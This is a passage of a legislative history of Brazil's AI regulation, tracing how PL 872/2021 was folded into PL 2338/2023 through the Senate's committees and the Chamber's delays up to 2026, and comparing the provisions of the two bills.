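The explanatory statement at the front of the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) mentions PL 872/2021 only as one of the bills that the new text would replace. It doesn't discuss Vital do Rêgo's articles or explain why the jurists chose not to build on them. When Mendes presented the draft, she praised the Chamber's bill as a pioneer for including internationally recognised principles and identifying the role of the sector's participants. (Valentim's first bill was older.)

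The statement gives the draft two aims, which explain why the jurists wanted a different kind of law. The first was to protect people whom AI systems already affect every day, for instance when they apply for credit or a public benefit. The jurists proposed rights because general values give these people little to invoke. The second aim was to give companies legal certainty through defined governance measures and a supervisory body. The jurists denied that the law had to choose between protecting people and encouraging innovation.

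They used risk classes to keep the burden proportionate. In the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of the 1 December meeting, Mendes described three pillars. The first gave rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, including the right to know about the system in advance and to receive an explanation. The second graded risks, banning a few uses and listing the high-risk ones. The third set governance measures for companies, with stricter measures for high-risk systems. Film recommendation and medical diagnosis would therefore have different duties, whereas Art. 4 of PL 872/2021 would apply the same duties to both.

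The draft also set obligations for providers, who develop AI systems, and operators, who use them professionally, and made both liable for damage. For high-risk systems, a victim would not have to prove fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault unless the company showed otherwise. The high-risk list included software for screening job candidates, so a rejected applicant would have had a much stronger basis for a claim than the principles of autonomy and solidarity.

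The draft still had a long list of principles, and several were close to Vital do Rêgo's, such as inclusive growth, non-discrimination and traceable decisions. This similarity is weak evidence that the jurists took them from his bill, because some also appear in the OECD's text. The draft, though, paired traceability with assigning responsibility to a person or organisation.

The jurists also wrote that Brazilian regulation should not be a legal transplant of foreign rules, and pointed to the country's inequality and structural racism. This was a change of emphasis from Vital do Rêgo, who had presented his bill as a way to bring foreign frameworks into Brazilian law. The jurists' approach still resembled the European Commission's 2021 proposal, in which banned and high-risk uses were also central.

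### From three bills to six

In June 2022, Senator Carlos Portinho asked for PL 5691/2019 to be joined with the other three bills. According to an entry of 16 February 2023 in the record of Vital do Rêgo's bill, the request lapsed because the presidency did not decide on it before the legislature ended, and the three original bills remained joined.

On 13 February 2023, the software companies' association Abes and a second organisation asked the Senate not to vote on the jurists' report until after a broad public consultation. Abes sent a separate letter with the business sector's position the same day, and detailed comments on the report in March.

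Abes had a reasonable case for consulting on the jurists' draft, although after the hearings and a hundred or so written contributions this could look like a delaying tactic. The hearings had ended more than six months before the jurists approved their draft, and the opinions of June 2022 were about the old bills. People had therefore commented on PL 872/2021 and its two rivals, but not on the new text that might become law.

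Pacheco then introduced PL 2338/2023, which used much of the jurists' draft, according to a later Senado Federal committee report. On 13 July 2023 Senator Jorge Kajuru asked the presidency to join PL 5691/2019 with Pacheco's bill and with the group that included PL 872/2021. According to Gomes, the Senate created the Temporary AI Committee (CTIA) on 15 August, at Pacheco's request, to examine the bills related to the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject.

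The next day the presidency granted Kajuru's request. It also added PL 3592/2023, a narrower bill on AI-generated images and recordings of dead people, and sent all six bills to the new committee. The same decision declared moot a 2021 request to consult the Senate's science and technology committee. On 23 August the Temporary AI Committee assigned the bills to Eduardo Gomes, who had been the rapporteur for PL 872/2021 in 2021.

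## 2023 to 2026: the bill is replaced by PL 2338/2023

When Senator Eduardo Gomes received the six joined AI bills in August 2023, PL 2338/2023 already had a large advantage. It contained most of the Commission of Jurists' draft, and its author was Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco, who had also created the commission and asked for the Temporary AI Committee.

PL 872/2021 had six articles and Pacheco's bill had 45. According to Gomes's summary in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda and draft report for a committee meeting in June 2024, Pacheco's bill kept the jurists' risk classes and their rights for affected people. It also had chapters on governance, civil liability, codes of good practice, serious incidents, and supervision with penalties. Companies would have had a year to prepare.

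### From six bills to ten, and back to eight

The Temporary AI Committee's 13 full members included Vital do Rêgo and Styvenson Valentim, who between them had written the three oldest Senate bills, so both could have argued for their own texts there.

The committee heard 83 speakers between 17 October and 1 November 2023, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024). The Senate had heard twelve in July 2021. The guests were also more varied. A lawyer from the trade union federation CUT was listed for one hearing in July 2024, whereas no union had spoken in the 2021 debate. Gomes's report mentions a warning from the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government, that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

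In February 2024 the Senate's presidency added four new bills, bringing the total to ten. One of them, PL 266/2024, was also by Vital do Rêgo and was much more specific than PL 872/2021. It would treat the use of medical AI without a doctor's supervision as illegal practice of medicine, and would void a court ruling drafted with AI unless a judge reviewed it. In June the presidency granted Senator Chico Rodrigues's request to detach his two bills, on advertising and on crimes involving manipulated images and voices, which left eight.

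### What Gomes wrote about PL 872/2021

From June 2024 on, every version of Gomes's report recommended approving PL 2338/2023 and declaring the other bills moot. He gave his reasons for setting PL 872/2021 aside in two sentences that also covered four other bills. He wrote that all five were essentially principles-based and that "in general, these bills are covered in the text of PL 2338/2023", while allowing for some variation in the legislative choices.

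The report does not assess PL 872/2021 separately. Gomes did not criticise the seven requirements in Art. 4 or explain which of them he was keeping, and the jurists had not discussed them either.

He did usefully observe in his summary of the bills that Art. 4 of PL 872/2021 has a similar structure to Art. 4 of Valentim's PL 5691/2019. That bill already called for AI to respect people's autonomy, be open to democratic scrutiny and be compatible with social and cultural diversity. All three also appear in the Montreal Declaration, which Vital do Rêgo cited, but Valentim's bill was more than a year older than PL 872/2021, so some of the wording may have come from the Senate's own files. If so, PL 872/2021 dropped intelligibility, which was on Valentim's list.

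### The amendments of 2021 come back

Gomes gave more attention to the 17 amendments that senators had filed to PL 872/2021 in May 2021 than to the bill itself. By his account, the new text included 12 of them at least in part.

Some of these amendments were counted generously. Two of the twelve, by Weverton and Rose de Freitas, would have deleted the guideline on "gradual adoption" of AI, which was easy to accept because the new text started from a different bill. Amendment 1, by Paulo Paim, would have required a study of the effect on jobs before anyone used AI in public or consumer services, and proof of a benefit to society. Gomes wrote that new rules on work covered its "logic", but by December he was describing those rules as minimum guarantees that only guide public policy, which is much weaker than requiring a study.

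Gomes openly rejected one amendment, No. 17, in which Valentim repeated the main rule of his PL 5051/2019, that AI may only assist human decisions. Gomes replied that people build many systems specifically to work unsupervised. His examples were a digital camera, which sets the exposure for someone who doesn't know how, and the protection systems in an electrical grid, which must act faster than a person can react. These are better examples than the spam filter and pacemaker of the 2021 debate, because he used them against a rule that someone had actually proposed. They also count against item V of PL 872/2021, which required tools for human intervention in every system, but less strongly, because a camera can have a manual mode.

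Vital do Rêgo's newer bill, PL 266/2024, was treated similarly to Paim's amendment. Gomes wrote that the text had "incorporated and expanded" the bill by strengthening the regulators of each sector. But giving those regulators a general role does not in itself prohibit the use of medical AI without a doctor.

### December 2024

The committee took almost six months to vote on the June report. It put off a decision on 9 July after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a postponement. Gomes read out a new version on 28 November. Brasil de Fato reported resistance at this point from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta.

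Most of the last changes favoured companies. Gomes lists them in the Senado Federal transcript of the 5 December meeting. A preliminary risk assessment, which the original bill required of companies, became merely good practice. AI in internet applications, such as the systems that recommend posts on social media, was removed from the high-risk list. Regulators could still add uses to that list but had to give reasons. The new text also provided for periodic studies of whether the law needed updating, similar to the periodic review that Senator Esperidião Amin had asked for in 2021.

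Gomes told the committee that the CNI now broadly agreed with the text, and he thanked the banks' federation and a coalition of digital-rights groups for their support. The committee approved his report that day. The processing record of Vital do Rêgo's bill, PL 872/2021, shows that the report recommended declaring the bill moot.

The full Senate voted on PL 2338/2023 on 10 December. Party leaders had requested a thematic debate on the bill that same day. A similar request in May 2021 had replaced the vote on PL 872/2021, but this time the Senate published the request and voted anyway. After two and a half years of hearings, it was harder to argue that nobody had been consulted.

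Gomes recommended rejecting all pending floor amendments, and the parties withdrew their requests for separate votes. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill's official record, lists four senators who voted against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Girão had chaired the 2021 debate. A commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) wrongly calls the approval unanimous.

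After approving PL 2338/2023, the Senate declared the other seven bills moot: PL 872/2021, PL 5051/2019, PL 5691/2019, PL 21/2020, PL 3592/2023, PL 210/2024 and PL 266/2024. The archive received the file for PL 872/2021 that evening. Two of the seven bills were Vital do Rêgo's, and one had passed the Chamber of Deputies in 2021.

### What the approved text contains

Unlike PL 872/2021, the approved text defines AI. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition closely follows the OECD's.

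PL 2338/2023 has two special risk classes. Art. 13 bans uses of "excessive risk", including systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. The digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) describes these as systems whose possible benefits cannot outweigh the harm. Art. 14 lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry stricter duties. Everything else has only light obligations, so a factory sensor and a police camera would no longer fall under the same seven requirements.

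Pereira (2025) sees a contradiction between the bill's design, inspired by OECD advice, and the Senate's decision to leave the big platforms' systems out of the high-risk class. The Senate's reason was freedom of expression. Gomes called the earlier wording too generic and said the law must never be used against free speech. The exclusion means some of the systems with the widest reach in Brazil have lighter duties than a tool that screens job applications for a mid-sized company.

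The text provides for a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), in which sector regulators supervise AI in their own fields and the data protection authority (ANPD) coordinates them and covers activities that have no regulator. This combines the positions of Ortunho, who in 2021 wanted a supervisor, and Luna Louro, who preferred the existing sector bodies. Penalties include warnings, suspension of a system, and fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per breach.

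### Which parts of PL 872/2021 reappear

| PL 872/2021 | Approved text |
|---|---|
| Human rights, democratic values and diversity (Art. 2) | Among the foundations |
| Privacy and personal data (Art. 2) | A foundation, and also a right of anyone affected |
| Transparency, reliability and security (Art. 2) | Principles, with trade secrets protected |
| Human intervention "whenever necessary" (Art. 2); tools that allow it (Art. 4, V) | Human oversight according to risk; a qualified right to human review for high-risk systems |
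| Autonomy (Art. 4, I) | Self-determination and freedom of choice, as a principle |
| No limits on choice of lifestyle (Art. 4, II) | No direct equivalent |
| Solidarity between peoples and generations (Art. 4, III) | No direct equivalent |
| Democratic scrutiny and control by the population (Art. 4, IV) | A public database of high-risk systems |
| Traceable decisions without discriminatory bias (Art. 4, VI) | A right to non-discrimination; record-keeping and measures against bias for high-risk systems |
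| Continuous risk management (Art. 4, VII) | Governance duties, with impact assessments for high-risk systems |

PL 2338/2023 keeps nearly all of Art. 2 of PL 872/2021 in some form. Of the requirements in Art. 4, it best preserves those an engineer or inspector could act on. It drops two, lifestyle and solidarity, which were the hardest to apply, and nobody seems to have argued for keeping them.

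Some of the policy guidelines in Art. 5 of PL 872/2021 also have counterparts in the approved text, which encourages training for workers. CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, notes that the text also provides for separate criteria for small companies and start-ups. PL 872/2021 would have helped start-ups with tax incentives instead.

The similarities in the table are weak evidence that one text was based on another. As with the jurists' draft, shared wording may come from the OECD principles. Gomes himself wrote that the principles in all the bills he examined showed "significant convergence" and repeatedly called for transparent, safe and unbiased AI. When five or six texts contain the same idea, it is hard to tell where the final one got it.

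The evidence of influence is somewhat better for the amendments, since Gomes linked some changes to specific ones. For example, he connected the lighter treatment of small companies to Amendment 16 and the rules on work to Amendments 1 and 15. Even in these cases, other senators had proposed similar changes to PL 2338/2023. PL 872/2021 may have affected the outcome more through the amendments senators proposed to it than through its own articles.

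### The rejected applicant again

The applicant who was turned down by a company's software, and who suspects her postcode was the reason, would be in a much stronger position under the approved text.

Art. 14 of PL 2338/2023 lists recruitment and the screening and assessment of candidates among the high-risk uses. It exempts tools that don't influence a decision, but software that scores and rejects a job applicant clearly does. The applicant would have a right to know beforehand that she was dealing with an AI system. After the rejection, she could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human review. The company would have to keep records and take measures against discriminatory bias. PL 872/2021 gave applicants no such rights.

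The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of technology, so a company with 40,000 applicants could argue that reviewing each rejection is unrealistic. At the committee's last meeting, Senator Humberto Costa raised the case of a hiring algorithm that someone had set to admit only white people. He called human review elementary and said that the text did not fully provide for it. Costa and Rogério Carvalho had proposed amendments to guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary punishments. Gomes rejected both in the *Complementação de Voto*. The amendments would have protected employees rather than applicants, but their rejection suggests that the Senate did not want a firm rule on AI in personnel decisions.

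If the company ignored her, she could complain to a public authority. Hiring has no regulator like those for aviation or medicine, so her complaint would probably go to the ANPD under its residual powers. The ANPD could fine the company or suspend the software. If she sued, the approved text would help her less than the jurists' draft, which made companies liable for high-risk systems without proof of fault. The Senate left liability to the Consumer Code and the Civil Code. But a judge must shift the burden of proof to the company if the way the system works makes it too hard for the victim to prove her claim.

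The company might still be able to argue that its software isn't AI, since the definition may not cover software that infers nothing and only applies scoring rules a programmer fixed in advance. The applicant would then have to rely on data protection and labour law again. The company would have a much weaker case for blaming the software's maker, because the text gives separate duties to those who develop a system and those who apply it.

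For now she has none of these rights, because PL 2338/2023 is not yet law.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A special committee took it up in May, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro (PP), from Vital do Rêgo's state of Paraíba, as rapporteur. Canziani had rewritten PL 21/2020, the Chamber's own bill of 2021, so her committee was examining the replacement for her text, and the Chamber had reason to reopen the Senate's choices.

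The committee's work plan, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), starts with how to define AI and which regulatory model to use. The Senate's guests had discussed the same questions four years earlier. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). It was still collecting views on 24 November at a seminar in Fortaleza, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

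The federal government also sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, the supervisory system. Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create federal bodies, so a system created only by a senator's bill would be open to challenge in court. If Congress passed PL 2338/2023 but not the companion bill, or if a court struck down the supervisory part, the applicant could have detailed rights but, again, only a judge to enforce them.

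In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios expected the two bills to reach the Chamber's agenda soon, and warned that the Senate's version could undermine the legal certainty it promised. On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote, saying that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also describes Ribeiro's report as unfinished. Waiting for the Senate makes procedural sense because senators could restore their own wording if the Chamber changed the bill.

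The Chamber then postponed the vote until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as keeping the subject on his agenda during the campaign. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to PL 2338/2023, so Ribeiro had a larger version of Gomes's task in the Senate.

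The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. A bill that has already passed the Senate does not lapse then, but the Chamber's special committees do. If the deputies have not voted by that date, the new Chamber will have to decide who examines the bill, and a new rapporteur could start the report again.
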